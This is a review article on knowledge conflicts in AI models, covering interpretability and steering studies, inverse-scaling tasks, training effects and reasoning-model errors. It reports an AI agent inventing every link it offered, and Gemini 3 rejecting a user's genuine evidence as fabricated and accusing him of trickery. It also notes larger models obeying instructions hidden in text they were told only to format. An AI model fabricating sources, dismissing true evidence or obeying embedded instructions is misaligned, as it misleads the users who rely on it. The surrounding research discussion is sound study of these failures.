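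After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed matrix, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies this step early, for example after layer 10, to read off a provisional answer. Because each layer's output is added to the vector, the same matrix can also score a single head's output, which shows whether that head adds more to the score for "Apple" or "Google". These readings can be misleading, especially in the early layers.

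Fouilhé and colleagues used this tool and found that, in every model family they tested, the true and false capitals separate clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Copying against recalling

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether the next word was "Google" or "Apple". GPT-2 small copied the false word in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Attention did more than the feed-forward layers to put the copied word ahead of the true one, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing.

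Several heads in the later layers copied "Google" to the end of the prompt. Two others, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total opposing effect. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention these two heads gave the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia, changing three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

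That apparent switch doesn't work in every model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models, then tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its heads were much less specialised, and their interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

They also found that over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subject areas, GPT-2 still usually copied the false word after the intervention. Ending the prompt with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") brought GPT-2's share of true answers to 49.8% without any change to the model's internals. The original prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, so much of the copying may just be a small model's tendency to finish a repeated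 sentence the same way.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used false-capital prompts like those of Yu and colleagues and kept only countries whose capitals the model knew. They switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2, and recorded how the answer's probability changed. The results suggest three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers add associated information to the tokens.
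2. Attention carries the question to the final token, first the relation ("capital of") and then the country.
3. In later layers, some heads bring in the remembered capital and others bring in the one from the context.

Jin and colleagues call the two groups in the third stage memory heads and context heads. Deleting heads that worked against memory raised the average share of remembered answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Deleting heads that worked against the context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

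The researchers chose which heads to delete using only questions about capitals, and the effect on other facts varied. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the heads raised the share of answers that came from the model's memory from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. The heads may also have other functions, and the researchers didn't measure what the models lost without them.

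Another of their experiments put a true sentence and a false sentence about a capital in the context. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the true sentence instead of recalling it. This fits the suggestion that the earlier answers in *Three Regimes* acted as part of the context, although GPT-2 XL is a much older model and the true sentence wasn't presented as the model's own reply.

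### Heads that change role

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tests whether memory heads and context heads are fixed types. If they are, each head should have the same effect whatever the false text looks like. The test uses ParaConflict, which Fouilhé and colleagues later reused. The dataset covers six kinds of fact, each with no false text, a single false sentence or a coherent false passage.

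The table shows how removing one head at a time from Gemma 2B changed the probability of the context's answer, in percentage points. These four heads had the largest effects with a single sentence.

| Head removed | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. A head's output depends on what earlier layers have added to the vectors, so the same weights can support memory in one prompt and the context in another.

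Interventions can also partly undo each other. With a coherent false passage, Gemma gave the remembered answer a 3% probability. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten brought it back down to 14%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the cause with a two-layer model that can both copy and recall, and is simple enough to analyse by hand. Its second head normally copies a word that the first head has marked, but starts recalling facts when the first head is removed. Someone who labelled both as context heads and deleted them to protect recall would therefore destroy it.

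Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by measuring every head before changing any. It uses four examples to choose a few heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, in every type of conflict. JuICE first runs the model unmodified and saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, positive for some heads and negative for others.

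The next table gives Gemma's average accuracy on the six kinds of fact, where the true answer is always the remembered one.

| Method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' deletion | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Deletion lowered Gemma's score by 17 points on questions with no conflict. Jin and colleagues had warned about this kind of damage, though two Llama models showed almost none. JuICE chose its heads using only facts about capitals, so its gains on founders and athletes show that it transfers fairly well. It can also make a model follow its context more. On five tests that reward this, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 51.1% for context-aware decoding.

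### One direction in layer 16

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied how a model chooses between its context and its priors, rather than which attention heads carry each answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts with the same question and false context. One prompt in each pair included an instruction to ignore the context, and the other included an instruction to answer only from it.

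They then ran both prompts and moved intermediate results from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer became readable only around layer 24. This suggests that the network first selects which source to use and retrieves the answer in later layers.

Next they searched layer 16 for a single direction that records the choice. A direction is a list of numbers, u, scaled to length 1, and multiplying it with the final token's vector h (the dot product, h · u) gives that vector's position along it. Minder and colleagues swapped this one number between the paired runs and adjusted u until the swap was as effective as possible at producing the other prompt's answer. To steer the model, they removed the instruction and set the position to a chosen value, c:

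new h = h + (c − h · u) × u

Everything at right angles to u stays the same. A value of 6 made the model favour the context, and −6 made it favour memory.

A question counted as correct only if the model gave the context's answer at one setting and the remembered answer at the other. The specially trained model did this for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never been trained on the task. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions.

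There were limits to how well steering transferred. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0% without worked examples, but with ten examples it did better than the steered trained model. Steering also carried over to arithmetic and to questions that needed an extra reasoning step, but models gave the context's answer more reliably when the text stated it directly. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had its own usable direction.

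A single direction seems hard to reconcile with heads that change role. Different heads might contribute in different prompts while their combined output still records the choice along that direction, but neither study tested this.

### "This" strawberry and "most" strawberries

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) studied the question in images, using a dataset called Visual CounterFact. They recoloured photographs of objects with a well-known colour to make 575 images, such as one of a blue strawberry. Another 877 images reverse a familiar size relation, for example by making a fly bigger than a strawberry.

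They asked about the colour of "this" strawberry (blue) and of "most" strawberries (red). The table gives accuracy on the colour questions.

| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

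The models reported altered colours almost as well as ordinary ones, and many of their mistakes were between similar shades, such as gold and orange. But when asked what colour most strawberries are, they often gave the colour in the picture. This error is called context bias, and it is the opposite of the error in the counting tests. Missing knowledge doesn't explain it, since the models gave the usual colour when the picture showed it. They did even worse on questions about what size things generally are, where LLaVA-Next got 32.2% correct on altered pictures and Qwen2-VL got 23.2%.

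Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to track the models' predictions on the "most" questions from layer to layer. In LLaVA-Next, the usual colour gained probability in the middle and later layers before the pictured colour overtook it near the end. The lead changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour cases, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's, so the three models don't all reach the wrong answer through a late switch.

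To steer the models, the researchers ran each altered picture with both questions, subtracted the internal vectors for the "most" question from those for the "this" question, and averaged the differences. Adding this average at several layers pushes the model towards answering from the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards answering from memory. The table shows how often this worked on questions the model had first answered wrongly.

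| Model | Colour: to picture | Colour: to memory | Size: to picture | Size: to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

The headline success rates, 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size, are for steering the model towards the picture. In this test, though, the model more often erred by following the picture when the question was about most strawberries. Correcting that error requires steering towards memory, which worked only about half the time.

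### Where the colour is and where the choice is made

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, offer an explanation for the imbalance. They used altered pictures for which a model correctly named both the colour shown and the usual colour, and looked for heads that affected which one it named. Each of the five models had 8 to 24 heads that strongly promoted the colour the question asked for. Removing them changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of answers about the colour shown.

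On this account, the model answers with the pictured colour by default and gives the remembered colour only when a small set of attention heads brings it in. Stopping those heads is therefore enough to steer the model towards the picture, but steering it towards memory requires getting them to work.

The imbalance is smaller when the heads are chosen differently. Lietzow and colleagues also selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, and removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of answers about the colour shown. Their results held in a test with stranger scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, though it used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

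Heads that favour the picture during a conflict may not be general-purpose vision heads either. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) stopped such heads from reading the image and found no loss of accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a photograph.

When a picture shows an object in an unusual colour, models sometimes report the usual colour instead. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) examined these mistakes in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal vectors for an altered picture and its original. The vectors differed about as much when the model gave the wrong colour as when it gave the right one. A simple classifier could also read the colour from early layers equally well in both cases. So when models get the colour wrong, it usually isn't because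 they failed to detect it.

In another experiment, they took vectors from a run with a yellow banana and inserted them into a run with a blue one. Replacing the vectors for every token switched 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing only the final token's vector switched almost none, even though Lietzow and colleagues got large effects by intervening only at that token.

The two results are compatible because the experiments swapped different things. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the picture, and in the middle layers its colour is still spread across the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture and changed the question, and the question's effect on the choice appears at the final token in later layers. It is less clear whether the usual answer or the visual answer forms first. The logit lens often shows the usual colour scoring higher at first and the pictured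 colour scoring higher later, while Lietzow and colleagues' swaps suggest that the visual answer is established earlier.

Steering helped much less in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments than in Golovanevsky and colleagues'. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, for InternVL2, which had answered 83.6% of 293 questions correctly before steering. Steering fixed 14 of its about 48 mistakes and introduced 3 new ones. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built their steering vector from the difference between two pictures instead of two questions, which may be why it was weaker. Strengthening the model's encoding of "blue" does little if the model has already encoded "blue" and isn't using it.

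### Why colour and counts might differ

None of these experiments on attention heads or steering used altered counts, so any explanation of why models follow the picture for colour but rely on memory for the number of legs is conjecture.

One possible explanation is that a changed colour provides more evidence. It covers the whole strawberry and so affects many image tokens, while a third leg occupies only a few. Another is that counting takes more work. A model can read a colour from almost any part of an object, but to count legs it has to find them, tell them apart and keep a tally. It can recall "two" without doing any of that. More attention to the right place may not be enough, which would fit the small gain when Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention to the counted parts.

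Size may be a weaker counterexample than it seems. Comparing two objects also takes several steps, and the models' answers still followed the picture. But when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, the models' choices agreed with their earlier ones only about half the time. The researchers suspect that the models were partly matching keywords.

The plain white backgrounds in Visual CounterFact's images may also contribute, since the models Vo and colleagues tested counted much better once backgrounds were removed.

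A picture of a blue chicken with three legs would allow a fairer comparison, because the same model could answer questions about both the color and the number of legs. Removing the attention heads that bring in remembered answers would then help to explain a wrong answer about the legs. If the model switched from "two" to "three", memory had been overriding a count that the model could make. If it switched to a scatter of other numbers, the model probably couldn't count the legs.

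### What steering can and cannot do

Steering can make a model favour one source, but someone has to choose which. Minder and colleagues' direction can't guide that choice, because both prompts in each training pair contained the same false text, so training could not have made the direction distinguish true pages from false ones. With the setting at 6, a model would accept both a correct report of the 2026 World Cup final and a page naming London as the capital of Poland, because the setting makes it favour whatever is in the context.

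The tests of JuICE have the same limitation. The experimenters count answers from memory as correct in one set of questions and answers from the context as correct in another, and they set the method to match. In practical use, something outside the method would have to determine the setting, perhaps an estimate of reliability like the one in Pham and Tran's system. Minder and colleagues leave for future work the problem of getting a model to adjust its own setting.

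Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so developers and people running open models can use it, but someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot.

An operator who doesn't know which source is right could run the model twice, once at 6 to get the context answer and once at −6 to get the memory answer. A mismatch would reveal the conflict. For the employee whose contract grants no paid holiday, the software could report both what the contract provides and what the law requires. In Minder and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Llama model got both answers right 73% of the time, so about a quarter of such reports would contain at least one mistake.

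## Whether scale, training and longer reasoning help

Many of the experiments used small or old models, so better models might make fewer of these mistakes. Early evidence on scale is mixed. Larger models followed examples with reversed labels that smaller models ignored, but they did worse when asked to change the ending of a famous phrase.

### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 32 worked examples with the labels swapped. In one task, they labelled favourable film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". The model then had to label a new review. The researchers scored its answers against the original, unswapped labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get every answer wrong.

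Averaged over six tasks, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels in its examples were reversed, so it followed the reversed labels 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, as if the examples had removed its prior without teaching it the reversed labels.

The small models were bad at learning from examples even when no prior conflicted with them, so they didn't necessarily rely more on their priors than large models did. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings could only be learned from the examples, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Small models still can't follow reversed labels, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

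### Famous phrases and redefined symbols

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of 99 entries, 11 won prizes, and three of those set a short instruction against a strong prior.

| Task | What the prompt asks | Right answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
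| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |

People had no difficulty with Memo Trap, Redefine or Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, nearly every family of models got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Results on Resisting Correction were more mixed, and some families recovered at the largest sizes.

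McKenzie and colleagues also attribute failures on a fourth task to a strong prior, but the models seem to make the opposite error, giving too much weight to the newest text in their context. The prompt tells the model to capitalise some sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Beyond a certain size, models increasingly obeyed those instructions, such as a request to list the seven dwarves.

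*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the decline in accuracy reversed in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example added to the prompt, the trend became flat or U-shaped on all eleven. On Memo Trap, however, the largest version of Google's PaLM recovered only slightly and stayed below chance.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Part of that gap is guaranteed because the problems were chosen for showing it. If asking for shorter answers can reverse the ranking, according to the title, the large models' errors may come more from writing long answers than from relying on what they memorized.

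Alam's board games resemble Redefine more closely, because reversing the rules redefines "winner". GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% under the normal rules and 63.2% under the reversed ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%. The newer model did better on both, and the gap shrank from 19.0 points to 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the 14 models that did better under the reversed rules than the normal ones, though at 71.7% it still scored below GPT-5.2.

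### How both results can be true

A toy calculation shows that the two findings from 2023 don't contradict each other. Suppose each piece of evidence in the context adds an amount r to the log-odds of the context's answer, and the prior subtracts an amount m. With n pieces of evidence,

log-odds of the context's answer = n × r − m

Suppose a small model has r = 0.02 and m = 1, and a large one has r = 0.15 and m = 3. The large model has a stronger memory (higher m), but it is also much better at using what it reads (higher r).

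| Evidence in the context | Small model follows it | Large model follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction | 27% | 5% |
| 32 examples | 41% | 86% |

The large model appears to rely on its prior more than the small one when given one instruction, but less when given 32 examples. The numbers are invented, and the effects of real examples don't add up so neatly. But the calculation fits the finding that one worked example helped on the contest tasks, and the replication with 31 models, where larger models more often kept giving the true capital when a single false sentence contradicted it. It also implies that whether larger models rely more on their priors depends on the evidence they are given.

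### What the training data encourage

Factors other than size also affect r and m. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to name handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth without one. A character always had the same label, so the network could store that label in its weights. But in some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label from the context instead.

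Increasing the number of bursty sequences made the networks learn better from context and store less in their weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, since each one then appeared less often, and so did giving a character several possible labels. Ordinary text has all these properties. The name of a minor figure in a novel may appear fifty times there and nowhere else, and a word such as "bank" means different things in different documents.

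When every character was equally common, the networks learned either to memorise characters in their weights or to learn them from context, at the expense of the other ability. They learned to do both when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. The networks memorised the common characters but never the rare ones, and could still learn new characters from context.

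This would help explain why models resist false claims about famous subjects more than about obscure ones. But it doesn't show what happens when the context conflicts with what a model remembers. When Chan and colleagues gave familiar characters new labels, they compared only the probabilities of the two labels in the context, so the remembered label could never be counted as the model's answer.

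In some runs, the models learned from context early in training, then gradually came to rely on what was stored in their weights instead. Something similar happens to much larger models in a later stage of training.

### Why reliance on context rises and then falls

Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, can eventually make a model worse at following supplied text, though it ought to make it better. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during this stage with contexts that contradicted what they had learned. Llama2-7B's context-following rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They found the same rise and fall in Pythia and Mistral models and with three sets of training data.

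Their explanation runs as follows.

1. The training data contain two kinds of question with a passage. One passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is what Emmy played. Only the passage can supply the answer. Another says the same of Einstein, and there the model's memory also suggests the violin.
2. Training corrects the model more when it is more wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the correction to that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose p starts at 2% for Emmy and 50% for Einstein. The corrections are then 0.98 and 0.50, so questions like Emmy's dominate and push the model to attend to the passage.
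3. Once the model reads passages well, it gets Emmy's question right and the correction nearly vanishes.
4. Most of the remaining pressure comes from questions like Einstein's. The model can make those answers a little more certain by drawing on memory as well, so training strengthens memory and attention shifts away from the passage.
5. Ordinary tests don't reveal the change, because memory and passage agree in them. It shows only when the two conflict.

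Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer network. They observed attention to the context rise and fall in Llama2-7B, as predicted, but they don't claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues also ruled out some simpler causes. They report that the fall still occurred when they removed facts that overlapped with the test questions, and when they trained only on the roughly 30% of one dataset that came with a context. The second result counts against the explanation in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, where Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on how rarely tuning data require a context. Still, models used context better when Wang and colleagues marked the examples that require it during training, so the scarcity of such examples may well contribute.

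Adding training examples with false passages can help a model follow its context, but in Goyal and colleagues' tests it helped only on similar tasks. Training on swapped names, for example, didn't teach a model to change the ending of a proverb. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained with supplied text relied on it more but stored less knowledge of their own.

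### Before and after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer models with the untuned versions they came from. The table shows how often the models followed the context when the false claim was a bare sentence and when it was a coherent passage.

| Model | Sentence: before tuning | Sentence: after | Passage: before tuning | Passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
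| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models far more resistant to a bare assertion but hardly more resistant to a well-written falsehood. Largely the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, so it worked mostly by changing how strongly those heads acted. In older results, tuning also made models more resistant to what was in their context. Tuned versions of PaLM never followed reversed labels more often than chance, while the untuned versions did, and tuning made models worse at repeating a misspelling.

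Pandere and colleagues used only false sentences. They regard the model's new resistance to them as good judgment, but a model that had become equally dismissive of true sentences would have produced the same results.

The figures also seem inconsistent with *Three Regimes*, where four of five large chat models accepted more than 95% of bare false claims. Differences in the questions probably explain some of this. Pandere and colleagues asked about capitals, official languages, company headquarters and athletes' sports, while the models in *Three Regimes* often didn't know the answer.

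### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. This could strengthen a prior, because the familiar action usually earns the reward. It could also weaken the prior, since the model is rewarded for changing course at the right moment.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small world in which they could calculate the right amount of stubbornness. A key normally opens a chest but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

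0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if the figure is above about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched with these probabilities. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed those figures to 10% and 77%. This made the models' choices more consistent after either one or two failures, but the models were no more likely overall to stick with a failing choice.

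However, when the training games showed the hammer following two failures in at most 1 of 232 cases, none of 90 runs learned to use it, and the models became even less likely to do so. Reinforcement learning can't reward an action that a model almost never takes. With four to eight times as much practice at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned. These models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on the game, so the thresholds won't carry over to a chatbot, but the mechanism may.

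Alam's training experiments with real vision-language models fit this account. Training on one set of game rules raised accuracy under those rules but lowered it below the starting level under the opposite rules. Training on both sets helped with two games the models hadn't practised. Teaching models to count legs on drawn figures raised one model's score on altered animals from 0% to 34.6%. Gains on logos, flags and game boards were much smaller and less consistent.

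### Reasoning back to the familiar puzzle

Reasoning at length before answering should help a model notice an unusual detail, but it also gives the model more opportunity to find reasons to dismiss it.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's, in which pairs of rabbits multiply each month, but its rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. The wording of another puzzle explicitly rules out the Tower of Hanoi, but a model treated this as a typing error.

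The table covers 80 altered puzzles. "Noticed" is the share of attempts in which a second model judged that the opening paragraphs took account of the altered condition. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

| Model | Right: short | Right: long | Noticed: short | Noticed: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
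| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 97.7% |

The most telling results come from the two Qwen3 models. With long reasoning, they noticed the change more often but got far more puzzles wrong, which poor reading can't explain. But Gemini's scores didn't change, and QwQ-32B did better than the model it came from. The 80 puzzles are also based on only ten ideas.

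Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning on the altered problems with the usual solution and with the correct one. Accuracy suffered little when up to about 40% of paragraphs resembled the usual solution, but dropped sharply beyond that. In failed attempts, the resemblance grew as the reasoning went on. The reasoning seems to lead the model toward the familiar answer, though the same pattern would appear if the model had already mistaken the altered problem for the usual one.

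Cutting the reasoning short is a poor solution. On altered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a limit of 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.6% to 51.5%, but it lowered the score on the original questions from 72.8% to 28.7%. Hints worked better than Jang and colleagues' summary suggests. The best of three hints, all meant to assure the model that the question contained no errors and should be followed as written, raised the score on the altered questions to about 43% without lowering it on the originals. Some of the failures on altered questions therefore occur because the model guesses that the user has made a mistake. Users do make mistakes, but a model that suspects one should say so instead of silently solving a different problem.

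These models date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning helped the somewhat newer ones in Alam's experiments, raising average accuracy by 17.9 points to 85.0% under normal rules, and by 21.6 points to 74.1% under reversed ones. When "KAP" and "POM" also replaced "winner" and "loser", the scores were 84.8% and 84.1%, so the gap nearly closed once the wording no longer suggested the usual rules. Alam capped responses at 1,024 tokens and never named the games in his prompts, both of which may have made the models less likely to fall back on a memorised solution.

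Reasoning also doesn't make models favor their priors in every case. The reasoning models that Wallat and colleagues tested often accepted false passages about stable facts. A fluent passage looks like information, so models accept it more readily than a strange condition in a famous puzzle, which looks like a mistake.

### Looking away from the picture

Long reasoning carries another risk with images, because the model may pay less attention to the picture as its own text gets longer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on all five tests of visual perception, though scores fell less for those trained by reinforcement learning alone than for those first trained on written examples.

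Liu and colleagues also measured attention to the image, which was lower in the reasoning models than in the original models and fell further with longer reasoning. In one example, a model correctly reported a grey wall after reasoning of normal length but answered incorrectly when the researchers made it reason for longer.

Part of such a decline is arithmetic, because every new token takes a share of a fixed total of attention. If 256 of 400 tokens are image tokens, equal attention gives the image 64%. After 600 more tokens of reasoning, it gives the image 26%. But dilution can't explain the whole decline, because attention to the user's instructions rose, and dilution alone would have lowered it.

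Accuracy usually rose with reasoning length and then fell, and models did worse with an empty reasoning section than with a normal one. The best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. These tests don't focus on pictures that contradict a prior, so a mistake in them may be plain misperception. Reasoning helped slightly in CounterCount, where the pictures do contradict a prior.

### Telling the explanations apart

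Larger models may fail because their memories are stronger, or succeed because they read better, and reasoning may rehearse the familiar answer until it wins. An experimenter could separate these with a family of open models in several sizes, using three versions of Memo Trap:

- The phrase alone, with no instruction. The odds of "fonder" measure the prior.
- An invented phrase with no usual ending, and an instruction to end it with "heavy". Success measures reading.
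- The famous phrase with the instruction. This is the conflict.

If priors cause the failures, then among models that read equally well, those with stronger priors should fail more often when the context conflicts with those priors. If reading ability matters more, models with equally strong priors should fail less often the better they handle the invented phrase. Half the conflict prompts should ask for the ordinary ending, because otherwise a model could pass by avoiding whatever sounds familiar.

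An experimenter could interrupt the model's reasoning every few hundred tokens and record the odds of each answer. If rehearsal is the cause, the right answer should start ahead and lose ground as familiar steps accumulate. The decisive test is to replace those steps with unrelated text of the same length and let the model continue. If the right answer recovers, the content of the reasoning caused the decline. If it doesn't, length alone may be enough to cause it. For a question about a picture, the experimenter could show the image again just before the answer. A recovery would mean that the model had been able to see the detail but had stopped using it.

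OLMo would suit the first part, because its training data is published and the experimenter could count how often each phrase occurs in it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have already tried their chest game on four public versions of OLMo-3-7B. A single failure had less effect on the model when its prior was stronger, and later training made it more likely to switch. The model couldn't yet play whole games reliably, so they couldn't test reinforcement learning on it.

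## When the evidence is about the present or the model's own situation

A model can't learn in training when a future conversation will take place or whether it will be a test. It has to work out both from context, and expectations from training can mislead it. Several mistakes of this kind in 2025 and 2026 show the problems an overriding prior causes in real use. They also show that a model sometimes has good reason to doubt the evidence people give it.

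### The wrong year

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results, it called them fabrications. Karpathy wrote on X that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" (quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). It also listed "dead giveaways" that supposedly showed real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated.

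Once Karpathy turned search on, Gemini looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. The headlines contained much the same information as the screenshots, but came from a tool instead of a user. Kawada and Kellis's models also accepted information from tools more readily than from users. That preference makes some sense, since anyone can edit a screenshot.

Other users have reported similar problems. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 2 models treat anything newer than their training data as a typo. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent offered to add supporting links to someone's website, but every link was invented. The agent then explained why it had treated 2026 as the future. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports asking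 Gemini 3 Pro to edit an article about recent events. The model's reasoning treated the article as fiction, which removes the reason to check its facts. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

### What Gemini should have believed

The end of a model's training data is the earliest plausible date for a conversation, not the most likely one. Suppose people use Gemini 3 for a year from its release on 18 November 2025, equally often each day. Only 44 of those 365 days fall in 2025, so a model with no other information about the date should guess 2026, with 88% confidence. The average conversation would take place in mid-May 2026, more than 16 months after the training data end, and none would be in 2024.

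A model doesn't learn its own release date in training, but it can learn that developers usually need months to prepare a model for release and that people then use it for a year or more. People also keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contain relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. As a result, the model may underestimate how recent its data are.

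Gemini may even have learned this mistake from its training data. Nearly every training text set after the cutoff is a forecast or a story, so a model could learn to treat anything with a later date as fiction. That rule would work in training but fail once the public began using the model. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests warning the model that search results will eventually surprise it as much as they would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave.

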